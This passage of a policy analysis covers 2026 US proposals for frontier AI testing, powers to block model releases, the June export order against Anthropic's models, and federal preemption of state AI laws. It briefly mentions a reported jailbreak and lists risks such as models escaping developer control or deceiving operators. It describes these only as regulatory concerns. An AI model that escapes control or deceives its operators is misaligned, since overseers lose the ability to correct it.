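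CAISI is also exposed to political pressure because the president can fire the secretary who controls it. The June action against Anthropic illustrates the risk. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected that the government had acted on a report of a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, with no formal test and no agreed threshold. Because the administration was on bad terms with Anthropic, outsiders could not tell whether it was responding to a danger or punishing a company it disliked. Published standards and a right to appeal in court would have made such an action harder to carry out, and easier to defend if the danger was real.

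The Energy Department's national laboratories have weapons expertise and funding that CAISI lacks. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design nuclear weapons, and Los Alamos alone has a budget of about $5 billion a year. Their scientists can judge whether a model's answer about a weapon is correct, which a tester without a security clearance often can't do. Hawley and Blumenthal wanted to put mandatory testing in the Energy Department. By mid-September they were pressing for a vote, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

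But the laboratories have other work to do, and the public would see little of their results. The laboratories are also customers of the companies they would be testing. OpenAI, for example, agreed in 2025 to run its models on a Los Alamos supercomputer.

CAISI and the laboratories are only partly alternatives. Since November 2024 a government taskforce on AI testing has included ten of the laboratories, the Defense Department and NIST, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. Congress could have kept CAISI as the developers' single point of contact and required it to bring in laboratory scientists for biological and nuclear tests.

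The FRONTIER Act relies on independent auditors instead. Very large developers would have to hire a licensed verifier, and King notes that the Commerce Department would set the qualifications and require the verifier to be institutionally independent of its client. The developer would still choose its verifier. This arrangement has failed before in accounting, where Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000 and approved accounts that hid the company's debts. Enron collapsed the next year. A frontier verifier might have only four or five possible clients, so losing one would hurt it even more. The government could reduce the problem by assigning verifiers to developers and paying them from a levy on the industry.

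The government may not need a private market for assessments, because there are so few companies to examine. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, argued that the government could assess about five laboratories faster and more independently than private assessors could. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) similarly proposes that government examiners test models and inspect safety practices from the beginning. Accredited private verifiers could help later, but only the government could impose binding consequences.

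This order seems better because a private market would take time to build, while CAISI and the laboratories could start with the people they already have. Auditors would be most useful for checking whether a company follows its own procedures from day to day, which is closer to the work outside evaluators could do with the access Anthropic and OpenAI promised them in September.

### What Cantwell wanted, and how far it was from Klobuchar's position

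Maria Cantwell argued for government testing before the September talks became public. At a Senate hearing in the summer, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, she said that federal agencies and the national laboratories must take the lead. She also criticized people who wanted companies to certify themselves so that the country could "go fast", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. Her witness, Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University, agreed that the government should use its biologists and nuclear weapons experts, and said that no other field accepts paperwork as an answer to dangers this large. Their criticism would also have applied to the self-certification in the earlier Thune-Klobuchar bill.

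On 9 September, Senator Maria Cantwell posted her concerns about the Senate talks on X and said that meaningful legislation had to include testing by scientists from the national laboratories (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). A few days later, Cantwell, who had chaired the Senate Commerce Committee for nearly half of the previous three years, said that Congress had "lost three years" on independent testing (Schlosser, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell warns of autonomous AI ‘swarms’*).

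Her framework of 7 October has six principles. The Senate Commerce Committee and Roll Call describe them as follows:

- **Standards.** NIST would write measurable, enforceable standards for models that could cause catastrophic harm. They would cover cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of human control, AI that improves itself, and agents that escape from their testing environments. Open-source models would get specialized standards, and NIST would update all of them regularly.
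- **Testing.** Government and independent experts would test models continually. No covered model could come out until an independent audit had confirmed that it met the standards.
- **Disclosure and accountability.** Developers would publish the risks they found and what they had done about them, and would report safety incidents, including unsafe self-improvement.
- **Partnerships.** Government and industry would work together on AI that defends against cyberattacks, and Washington would help states and cities protect essential services.
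- **People affected by AI.** Cantwell included protections for children, training for workers, and human oversight when AI is used in consequential decisions.
- **International cooperation.** The United States would lead other countries in adopting common safety and security standards.

The framework contained no legislative text and did not specify penalties. A Democratic committee aide told Roll Call that penalties could be civil or criminal, depending on the violation, and that the principles might become more than one bill. The aide also suggested that testing for biological and nuclear weapons risks might need national security experts, while a third party might be well placed to test whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape.

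Cantwell co-sponsored Young's bill, *S. 3952* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which was introduced in February and would have had CAISI develop voluntary testing standards. By October she wanted mandatory standards and an audit before release.

Klobuchar's public position was close to this. She told Rozen that a deal had to include "requiring developers to work with government experts to verify and test models". Scientists from the national laboratories are government experts, so her statement was compatible with Cantwell's condition of 9 September. Klobuchar did not say that a model would have to pass before its developer could release it, or that outside auditors should take part, but two Democrats who agreed on mandatory government testing could probably have settled these differences.

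Cantwell's position was further from the draft. By Rozen's account, the draft allowed the secretary to ask for proof and send auditors, while Cantwell's framework required testing whether or not the secretary wanted it. An administration that took the risks seriously might have done much the same under either law, but one that didn't might have ordered no tests under the draft. Trump's satisfaction with the government's existing powers gave Cantwell reason to worry about that.

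The position of Cruz, the Republican chair, was less clear. Roll Call reported in October that he wanted a role for "independent judges" in AI safety. He may have meant either the federal courts, which the negotiators wanted to involve in decisions to block a model, or outside experts who would judge the models themselves. If he meant experts, his position was closer to the FRONTIER Act's private verification than to the government testing that both Democrats wanted.

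## Stopping the release of an unsafe model

Rozen reported on 11 and 14 September that the negotiators wanted the government to be able to block the release of models it considered unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court, but were still discussing how much power it would have. Gold also described disagreements over how far the bill should go.

These reports leave it unclear when a judge would have become involved. Rozen wrote that the bill would bring in the courts if the government "wants to block" a release, which sounds as if officials would need a judge's approval first. But she also wrote that companies could challenge "that decision", which sounds as if the government would decide and a company could sue afterward. The senators may well not have decided yet.

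### An agency order or a court injunction

With an agency order, the commerce secretary tells the developer to stop, and the developer must obey unless a court lifts the order. The Federal Aviation Administration used this kind of power in March 2019, when it grounded Boeing's 737 MAX by emergency order three days after the second of two fatal crashes.

If the government needs a court injunction, it has to persuade a judge before anyone must stop. The Consumer Product Safety Commission has to do this when it wants an imminently dangerous product off the shelves at once.

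| | Agency order | Court injunction |
|---|---|---|
| Who goes to court | The developer | The government |
| Burden of proof | The developer must show that the secretary acted unlawfully or unreasonably | The government must show that it will probably win and that serious harm is likely |
| The model during the case | Unavailable, unless a judge pauses the order | Available, unless a judge grants a temporary halt |
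| Who bears the delay | The developer and its customers | The public, if the model is dangerous |

The first ruling in a case, on whether the model stays available during the lawsuit, matters more for AI than for most products. Developers replace their best models within months, and a lawsuit can easily take longer, so the side that wins that ruling gets most of what it could win from the whole case.

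### The law a judge would apply

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets people challenge a federal agency's decision in court, and it would have governed agency orders unless the bill provided otherwise. A judge must set aside a decision that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or against the law. The judge normally considers only the evidence the agency had at the time, and asks whether officials looked at the important facts and gave a sensible explanation, not whether the judge would have made the same choice.

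This favors the government, especially on technical questions. In a 1983 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court told judges to be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science, which fairly describes AI testing. Judges defer less on what a statute means. Since *Loper Bright*, a 2024 decision, they have interpreted unclear laws for themselves, so they would have decided what a vague word like "unsafe" meant.

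A developer could ask the judge to pause the order during the case. It would then face roughly the same test as anyone who wants a preliminary injunction, which is an injunction that lasts until the court decides the whole case. The test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (2008). Whoever asks for the injunction must show four things:

1. They will probably win the case.
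2. Without the injunction, they will probably suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later judgment cannot undo.
3. The balance of hardships is in their favor.
4. The injunction is in the public interest.

In *Winter*, environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California because they believed it injured whales and dolphins. The lower courts had ordered the Navy to shut the sonar down whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards. The Supreme Court lifted that restriction, holding that a mere possibility of irreparable harm was not enough to justify the order and that the Navy's need to train outweighed even likely harm to the animals.

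The requirement that harm be likely is a serious problem for a law about catastrophes. A 1 percent chance that a model will help someone start a pandemic is a good reason to keep it off the market, but it does not make a pandemic likely. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued in dissent for a sliding scale, on which a lower probability of harm is enough if the case is otherwise strong. Government lawyers could reply that the release itself is the irreparable harm. They could also point out that the Court deferred to naval officers on national security, though a judge may not defer as much to the Commerce Department.

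The size of the harm did count in an older case. In 1979 the government asked a federal judge in Wisconsin to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The judge granted the injunction, reasoning that only a mistake in the magazine's favor could contribute to nuclear war. But the Atomic Energy Act expressly allowed such injunctions.

Under some statutes, agencies used to face an easier test than other parties when they asked a court for a temporary order. The Supreme Court ended much of this in 2024, in a case about seven Starbucks employees in Memphis who were fired while organizing a union. The National Labor Relations Board wanted a judge to reinstate them while it heard their complaint, and courts in that part of the country required only "reasonable cause" to believe that the company had broken the law. The Harvard Law Review's note on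 the case, *Starbucks Corp. v. McKinney ex rel. NLRB* (2024), explains that all nine justices thought the ordinary four-part test applied, because nothing in the labor statute displaced it. Eight of them also refused to defer to the Board's preliminary view of the facts and the law. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that under the easier test it was "hard to imagine how the Board could lose".

The practical effect may be smaller than it sounds, because the evidence in a case probably matters more than the wording of the test. According to the note, judges using the easier test had denied nearly half of the Board's requests, while judges using the four-part test had denied only about 30 percent.

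Still, to make an injunction easier for the government to get, the senators would have had to write a different test into the bill. Judges would not have relaxed the usual test just because the bill said "the secretary may seek an injunction." Congress has set a different test for the Federal Trade Commission, which can get a preliminary injunction if it is likely to win and the injunction would serve the public interest. Courts have generally not required the commission to prove irreparable harm as well.

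### One model under both designs

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 March and expects to earn $20 million a day from it. On 20 February, government testers find a jailbreak that makes the model give useful help with a dangerous pathogen. They estimate a 2 percent chance that the model would lead to a $500 billion disaster within a year. The developer's own scientists think the help adds little to what is already available, and put the chance at 0.1 percent. A full court case would take until the end of August.

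If the secretary can issue an order, the model does not come out on 1 March. The developer sues and asks the judge to pause the order. The government's estimate is debatable, but the testers have documented their methods and answered the developer's objections, so the judge probably leaves the order in place. Six months of lost sales would cost the developer about $3.6 billion, so it would most likely strengthen the model's safeguards and negotiate with the secretary long before the six months are up.

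If the government needs an injunction, its lawyers have to go to court within days. They can ask for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant almost immediately for up to 14 days and then extend for another 14. This could hold the model back until 20 March. By then the judge has to rule on a preliminary injunction. A judge who strictly follows *Winter* would refuse it, because the government itself estimates a 98 percent chance that no disaster will happen. The developer would then release the model 19 days late.

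If the testers are right, six months on the market carry an expected loss of $5 billion, which is more than the sales are worth. If the developer is right, the expected loss is only $250 million, and a six-month halt would lose far more in sales than it saved. Lost sales are a crude measure of a halt's harm to society, but the comparison shows how much the choice of design matters. No one can establish which estimate is correct before the ruling, so the testers get the benefit of the doubt under an agency order, and the developer gets it under an injunction.

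Combining the two would probably work better than either alone. The secretary could order a halt of perhaps 30 days, which would lapse unless a judge extended it. The judge would weigh the size of the possible harm as well as its probability. This would let the government act immediately, but it could not keep a model off the market for long without convincing someone outside the administration.

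### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The Commerce Department had in effect already blocked two models in June, without a law written for the purpose. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter barring it from giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including foreigners in the United States and even Anthropic's employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. Fable was the public version, and Mythos was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, for a smaller group of customers. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

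The two sides disagreed about what had happened. Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable that made a cyber weapon usable. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular piece of code and fix its flaws, and that it had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The department did not publish its evidence.

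Export law was a poor fit. Rozenshtein considered the legal basis plausible, but doubted that using a model over the internet counts as an "export", since the model never leaves the company's servers. The House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to such remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the department cited a rule about military intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to every foreigner.

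Export controls depend on who uses a technology, but an American criminal could have exploited the same jailbreak. If Anthropic had been able to check nationalities, it could have complied with the letter and left the model available to that criminal. Rozenshtein notes that a ban on foreign employees could also shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

The order was also hard to challenge in court. The U.S. Code exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on judicial review, so a company cannot simply argue that such an order is arbitrary. It can still argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. On 23 June, a legal technology company that wanted access to the models sued. A week later, the department lifted the controls after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable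 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July (Xinhua, 2026, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

Defenders of the order thought the government was using the law for its proper purpose. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless presents the case that these controls have always covered software and intangible technology, and that a frontier model is the kind of civilian product with military uses they exist to control. Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus wrote that a company that describes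 its product as a munition will eventually find a government that believes it.

Critics of the order included people who usually disagree about AI. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, who could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security, and found it "cartoonish" either way. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, feared that Chinese-born researchers would leave American laboratories. The administration was already fighting Anthropic over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. That is some evidence of a political motive, although his department did not issue the order.

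The best thing about the June order was its speed. But the department never said what Anthropic would have to do to get the models back, or whether a rival's model with the same weakness would be treated the same way. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* argues that without broader safety rules, the department may have only private, one-off orders to use. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in statute, and that the June order did not follow those principles.

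### Whether the government should have the power at all

The main argument for giving the government the power to block a release is speed. If a model can help someone make a pathogen, the only useful time to act is before that person has access. Courts can also act quickly, as restraining orders show, but a judge with no technical staff would have to decide within days whether to believe the government's biologist or the company's. Testing is likely to take longer than the hearing, so early access to models would save the government more time than avoiding the courts would.

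Speed also makes mistakes more likely. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and that a general standard of withdrawing models over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all releases. A wrongful block can also weaken security, since defenders of computer systems use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. Thune told reporters on 14 September that Congress could put guardrails around the "more consequential threats" without hurting the country in the AI race. Applied to a power to block releases, that would mean judging a model by how much danger it adds to what is already available, rather than by whether anyone can misuse it.

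The hardest objection to answer is that an administration could misuse this power politically. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that an administration able to block a company's revenue can demand concessions unrelated to safety, including restrictions on speech. A developer might agree quietly because a lawsuit would take too long. Courts offer some protection, but they cannot stop a threat that no one reports. Anthropic's dispute with the government was public, and in March 2026, according to the website Tech Jacks Solutions, a federal judge blocked the government's designation of the company as a "supply chain risk" and described the administration's conduct as retaliation.

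A secretary could also let a dangerous model through because its developer is a friend of the president. This abuse gets less attention, and neither design would prevent it. Since a 1985 Supreme Court decision, judges have generally refused to review an agency's choice not to enforce a law. Congress could require an automatic halt after certain test results, or require the secretary to publish the reasons for allowing a model that failed its tests.

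Like the testing power, a power to block a "release" might not have covered models that a company uses only internally. Such a model can still escape its developer's control or help an employee cause serious harm. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a research group on law and AI, called for more visibility into internal uses, mandatory incident reports, and clearly defined government powers to respond. Halting internal use would be harder to enforce, since nobody outside the company would notice if it kept running the model. A halt could also interrupt safety research on the model. An order to isolate the model from the internet and limit who can use it would often be more sensible than an order to switch it off.

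Published models present the opposite problem, because everyone can see them but no one can recall them. A company that sells access through its own servers can withdraw a model in an evening, as Anthropic did. If it has published the model's files, thousands of people may already have copies, which an order to the developer wouldn't affect. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* makes a similar point about export controls, arguing that they work only where there are physical chokepoints. The government would therefore have to act before publication. The case for a short agency order is strongest here, because a court ruling even a day after publication would come too late to stop the model from spreading.

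Such an order might run into the First Amendment, because courts have treated some computer code as speech and are very reluctant to let the government stop speech in advance. They have not settled whether a model's files have the same protection. Even a victory in court might not last. Six months after the government won its injunction against *The Progressive*, a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information about the hydrogen bomb, and the government dropped the case.

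## Deciding what happens to state AI laws

Even if the federal government had no objection to a model's release, the model would still have had to comply with state law, and the negotiators wanted to change that. Two Senate aides told Rozen that part of the measure would block states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks from AI models, and one gave nuclear and biological weapons as examples. A few days later Stan wrote that the draft would "override state AI laws", which sounds much broader, but she was summarizing Rozen's report and had no separate source for the clause.

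The aides did not name any state laws or say whether the bar would be permanent. It is also not known whether the bar would have covered future state laws, or lawsuits by injured people under ordinary negligence law. The bar could also have protected developers too small for the draft's own duty of care, which would have left them with no rules on these risks.

### Floors, ceilings and whole fields

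Under the Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over state law. This is called preemption, and Congress can decide how far it goes. It can set a floor that states may exceed, such as the federal minimum wage, and many states require employers to pay more. It can also set a ceiling, as it did for slaughterhouses, where states may not add to the federal requirements.

Congress also decides how much state law to displace. It can displace only conflicting state rules, meaning those that a company cannot obey without breaking federal law or that obstruct what Congress was trying to achieve. Or it can reserve a whole field for federal law, which displaces even state rules that agree with the federal ones.

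The choice could greatly affect laws such as California's SB 53. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists four main duties under the law. Developers must publish a safety framework, post a report before offering a new frontier model to others, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency services office, and report critical safety incidents. The law also protects whistleblowers, and the state attorney general can seek penalties from companies that break it, according to the Office of the Governor of California (2025). The table shows how four possible clauses would affect these duties. The third, a ceiling limited to nuclear and biological weapons, is closest to the aide's examples.

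| SB 53 duty | Federal floor | Conflicting rules only | Ceiling for weapons risks | Whole field of frontier AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Survives | Survives | Survives for cyberattacks and loss of control | Falls |
| Post a report on each new model | Survives | Survives, unless federal law keeps test results secret | Survives without the weapons assessment | Falls |
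| Send risk assessments to the state | Survives | Survives, with the same exception | Survives for other risks | Falls |
| Report safety incidents | Survives | Survives, with the same exception | Survives for incidents such as a model escaping control | Falls |
| Protect whistleblowers | Survives | Survives | Probably survives | Unclear, since this is partly employment law |

A federal ceiling for weapons risks would split SB 53. California could ask how a company stops its agents from hacking other people's computers, but not how it stops a model from helping with a pathogen. That might be acceptable if the federal duty covered pathogens well. But if the bar on state laws covered more risks than the federal duty did, nobody would regulate the extra risks. The senators' unsettled definition of catastrophic risk therefore affected both what developers would owe and what states could no longer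 ask of them.

Small differences in wording can also decide which laws fall. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, examined a House discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June, before they introduced the FRONTIER Act. For three years it would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Bullock compares this with two phrases from other preemption disputes:

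- "Relating to" is very broad. It would reach any state law with a connection to AI or a reference to it.
- "Expressly regulates" is narrow. It would reach only a law that names the forbidden subject in its own text.

He places "specifically regulating" between them and expects courts to ask what a state law does in practice. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that could no longer walk. Federal law controlled how slaughterhouses operate and had no similar rule about sales, but the Supreme Court struck down the ban as applied to slaughterhouses because in practice it regulated how they operated. A state that banned the sale of models trained in a certain way would probably lose for the same reason.

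On this reading, the House draft would have gone well beyond frontier safety. Bullock thinks it would almost certainly have displaced a California law on disclosing training data and a Texas law that, among other things, forbids developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points to chatbot laws as a hard case. The draft exempted state rules on how companies offer a product to the public, but a company may be able to follow such a rule only by changing how it trains the model. The Senate aides' phrase "certain risks" suggests their bill would displace fewer state laws, though a court could not use a phrase from an interview to decide which ones.

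### From the moratorium to the draft

Cruz floated a moratorium on state AI laws at a hearing in May 2025, where Altman told him it was hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation". The House passed a ten-year ban as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. Republicans were moving that bill through a procedure that avoids the 60-vote requirement but allows only provisions that affect the budget, so Cruz made the ban a condition of funding. The Texas Tribune reported that states could draw on a $500 million fund for AI infrastructure only if they gave up regulating AI for ten years. Cantwell warned that a loophole also put all $42 billion of federal broadband funding at risk.

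Many Republicans disliked it as well. Cruz's home state, Texas, had just adopted a broad AI law, and Republican state senator Angela Paxton called his plan "federal overreach". Senators Blackburn, Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson opposed it, and so did most Republican governors.

Cruz then negotiated a compromise with Blackburn that would have cut the ban to five years and exempted laws on child safety and the use of people's likenesses, as long as those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that Blackburn abandoned the deal within a day. She joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the whole provision, and the Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 shortly after 4 a.m. on 1 July 2025.

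The margin exaggerates how many senators opposed preemption. Cruz voted to remove his own provision after the deal collapsed, and he said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stood by it. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against removal. The vote does show that Republicans could not stay united behind a ban that came with no federal protections. Jim Steyer of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media complained at the time that the ban offered "nothing in return at the federal level", in a statement quoted by Brown and O'Brien (2025) in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*.

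Blackburn's later work supports this reading. In March 2026 she released a draft for "one federal rulebook for AI" that would also have placed a duty of care on developers, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The September talks involved the same bargain, in which Democrats would give up some state laws for a federal duty.

Democrats had reasons to doubt the bargain was sincere. Biometric Update's *Senator Cruz faces obstacles in bid to preempt state AI standards* reported that Cruz vowed to revive the ten-year moratorium two months after the 99-1 vote. Late that year, House Republican leaders tried and failed to attach preemption to the annual defense bill.

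Trump then acted without Congress. His executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. States on the list could lose some of their broadband money, a threat similar to the one the Senate had removed from Cruz's provision in July. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration would have to win in court or get a statute from Congress, which the order also requested.

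The order also gave Democrats a reason to worry about the draft, because the department that would have enforced the new federal duty was the same one Trump had told to look for state laws to challenge.

### What the states stood to lose

California's SB 53 had been in force since 1 January 2026, the date given in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's RAISE Act was due to take effect a year later, and Illinois lawmakers had passed SB 315. The three measures are much alike, but New York's and Illinois's are stricter in places. California gives developers 15 days to report most critical incidents, while the other two states give them 72 hours. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeated violations in New York and Illinois. Illinois also requires outside audits.

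While the senators were negotiating, California Governor Newsom signed two more AI bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September. SB 813 sets up a voluntary system, starting on 1 January 2027, in which the state approves independent organizations to assess AI models. An Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysis called these organizations "effectively super-auditors", able to judge whether a model goes beyond the legal minimum. AI safety groups supported the bill and technology trade associations opposed it. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and transparency, according to CIO Dive.

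Neither law requires developers to be audited, so a ban on enforcing state rules about weapons risks might not have affected either. Preemption of the whole field could have ended both, or at least left California's assessors with few state rules to check developers against. The FRONTIER Act would have created its own federal licenses for verifiers, and two systems for the same few companies would be hard to justify, but only California's existed. State senator Jerry McNerney, who sponsored California's bill, said the state was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to, according to his office.

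Newsom signed many other AI laws that month. Lau and colleagues list rules on companion chatbots for children and a ban on using AI alone to decide whether to discipline or fire workers. A clause about catastrophic risks would not have affected these laws. The negotiators probably described the clause so narrowly for this reason, since laws that protect children had helped to defeat the moratorium.

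### The case for one national rule

The usual argument for overriding state AI laws is that complying with many different ones costs too much. That argument was weak for frontier models in September 2026, because a developer could meet all three states' reporting deadlines by meeting the shortest one, and the companies affected were among the richest in the world.

The argument about who should decide is stronger. A developer normally trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest state in effect sets the rule for everyone, including people who have no vote there. Florida was already trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. If it succeeded, one state would have halted a company's work for the whole country. Another state could demand changes that make a model less safe. California's legislators accepted this reasoning within their state,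 since SB 53 preempts local regulation of frontier models.

The federal government is also much better equipped for the job. A pandemic would cross state lines, and no state has weapons scientists like those at the national laboratories. Bullock, who opposes broad preemption, still thinks it is vital to build this expertise in Washington before a crisis, because no government can do it in a few months. He gives the example of the Illinois audit law, which requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" but gives no agency clear power to write them. Under the House draft, a federal agency would have set the requirements.

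### The case for keeping state laws

State laws already worked to some extent, while the federal duty would have depended on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who Bullock notes had generally been skeptical about AI safety. California's attorney general, by contrast, does not answer to the president. SB 53 also makes companies publish their safety plans. Nobody has reported that the draft would have let the public see the proof companies gave the secretary.

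Bullock describes xAI's published framework as bare and general, and thinks SB 53 gives California no realistic way to demand a better one.

Bullock thinks the greater loss would be the laws that states have not passed yet. The California Legislature wrote in SB 53 that smaller developers' models might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that more legislation might then be needed. States have passed AI laws far more easily than Congress has, so a federal ceiling adopted in 2026 could stay in place for years after models had outgrown it. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, made the same objection to the House draft in June, telling Roll Call (2026) that preemption would be a "generational mistake". In September, ARI and its allies asked the Senate for a federal floor.

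Few of the critics rejected preemption outright. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", according to ArcaMax. Cantwell opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak, Roll Call reported. Bullock would accept federal rules on audits, disclosure and incident reports if they replaced only state rules on the same subjects.

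Such an exchange is fair only if the federal government issues and enforces its standards. Congress could have delayed preemption until the Commerce Department had issued the standards and had the staff to enforce them. It could also have let state attorneys general enforce the federal duty if the secretary did not. The House draft already allowed them to seek injunctions. A delay would also have given the companies a reason to want the standards finished quickly, because they would have had to obey state laws until then.

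## Dealing with AI companies and safety groups

By 10 September, the companies the bill would have regulated and the groups that wanted it to be strict were commenting on its text, mostly in private. Anthropic's position is the best known because its objections and its own complete bill both reached the press.

### Anthropic's two objections

Around 22 October Punchbowl, a news outlet that covers Congress, reported that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had been close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. The financial news service Newsquawk relayed the report alongside third-quarter company results and a list of earnings due on 23 October, so the report can't date from the summer. Punchbowl's report appeared about three weeks after news of the stall, but the disagreement may go back to September.

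Punchbowl's anonymous sources said Anthropic wanted the bill to require public disclosures about the risks of its systems and objected to giving the Commerce Department an "ongoing injunction power". Negotiators have reasons to blame outsiders when talks are going badly.

The first request would have made the bill stricter, and it suggests that the senators' text did not already require companies to inform the public. That fits Rozen's account, in which companies would give their proof to the commerce secretary. If the bill had also overridden California's rule that developers publish their safety plans, outsiders could have ended up knowing less than before. Anthropic already published such plans, so a national requirement would mostly have burdened rivals that disclosed less, though that doesn't make the requirement a bad idea.

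The second objection is harder to interpret. An ongoing power could mean that the department may go to court whenever it considers a model dangerous, or that a court order stays in force and lets officials keep supervising a company. Anthropic's own bill let the department ask a judge to halt a model, so the company was probably objecting to how easily the department could get an order, or how long the order would last.

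Anthropic had asked for strong federal powers in June in its Advanced AI Framework, which called for governments to "go beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation of AI" (Quartz, 2026). States would keep their existing rules unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as Anthropic's proposal. The company also wanted governments to be able to stop dangerous deployments, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, which described the framework as an attempt to set the terms of a debate that was moving largely without the company. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that same month, and the bill the company took to Congress was much more cautious about giving governments the power to block deployments.

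### What Anthropic's leaked bill proposed

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. A company spokesperson confirmed the draft and called it "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Anthropic said only that it had shared the text with a small number of offices working on the issue, so it is unclear whether the three negotiators had it.

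The bill would have worked as follows:

1. Frontier developers write safety frameworks, publish a report on each new frontier model, protect whistleblowers, and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department.
2. Independent evaluators register with the department and periodically examine each developer and its models. The developer may pay them, as long as the payment does not depend on the results.
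3. An evaluator who finds an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill must tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.
4. The department can then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model's release or use.

The judge could grant the request only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model evading its developer's controls. The list Politico reported does not include nuclear weapons, which Cruz had named as a subject of the Senate talks.

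| | Senate draft, as reported | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks developers | The commerce secretary, who can demand proof and send auditors | Verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department | Evaluators who certify themselves and register with the department |
| Who can stop a model | The government, subject to challenge in court | The government | A federal judge, at the department's request |
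| Which state laws fall | Laws on "certain risks" from AI models | Some laws on frontier AI | Some laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports, and state orders to suspend a model over catastrophic risk |
| Whether the department can tighten the rules | Not reported | Yes, it sets and reviews minimum requirements | No |

Hashim thought the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act but found parts of it better. It had good provisions on how companies secure their models, and it dealt with models that escape containment and with AI that automates AI research. Cantwell's October framework also covered the last two dangers, so these parts might have been useful to the Senate whatever happened to the rest of the bill.

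### The criticism and Anthropic's reply

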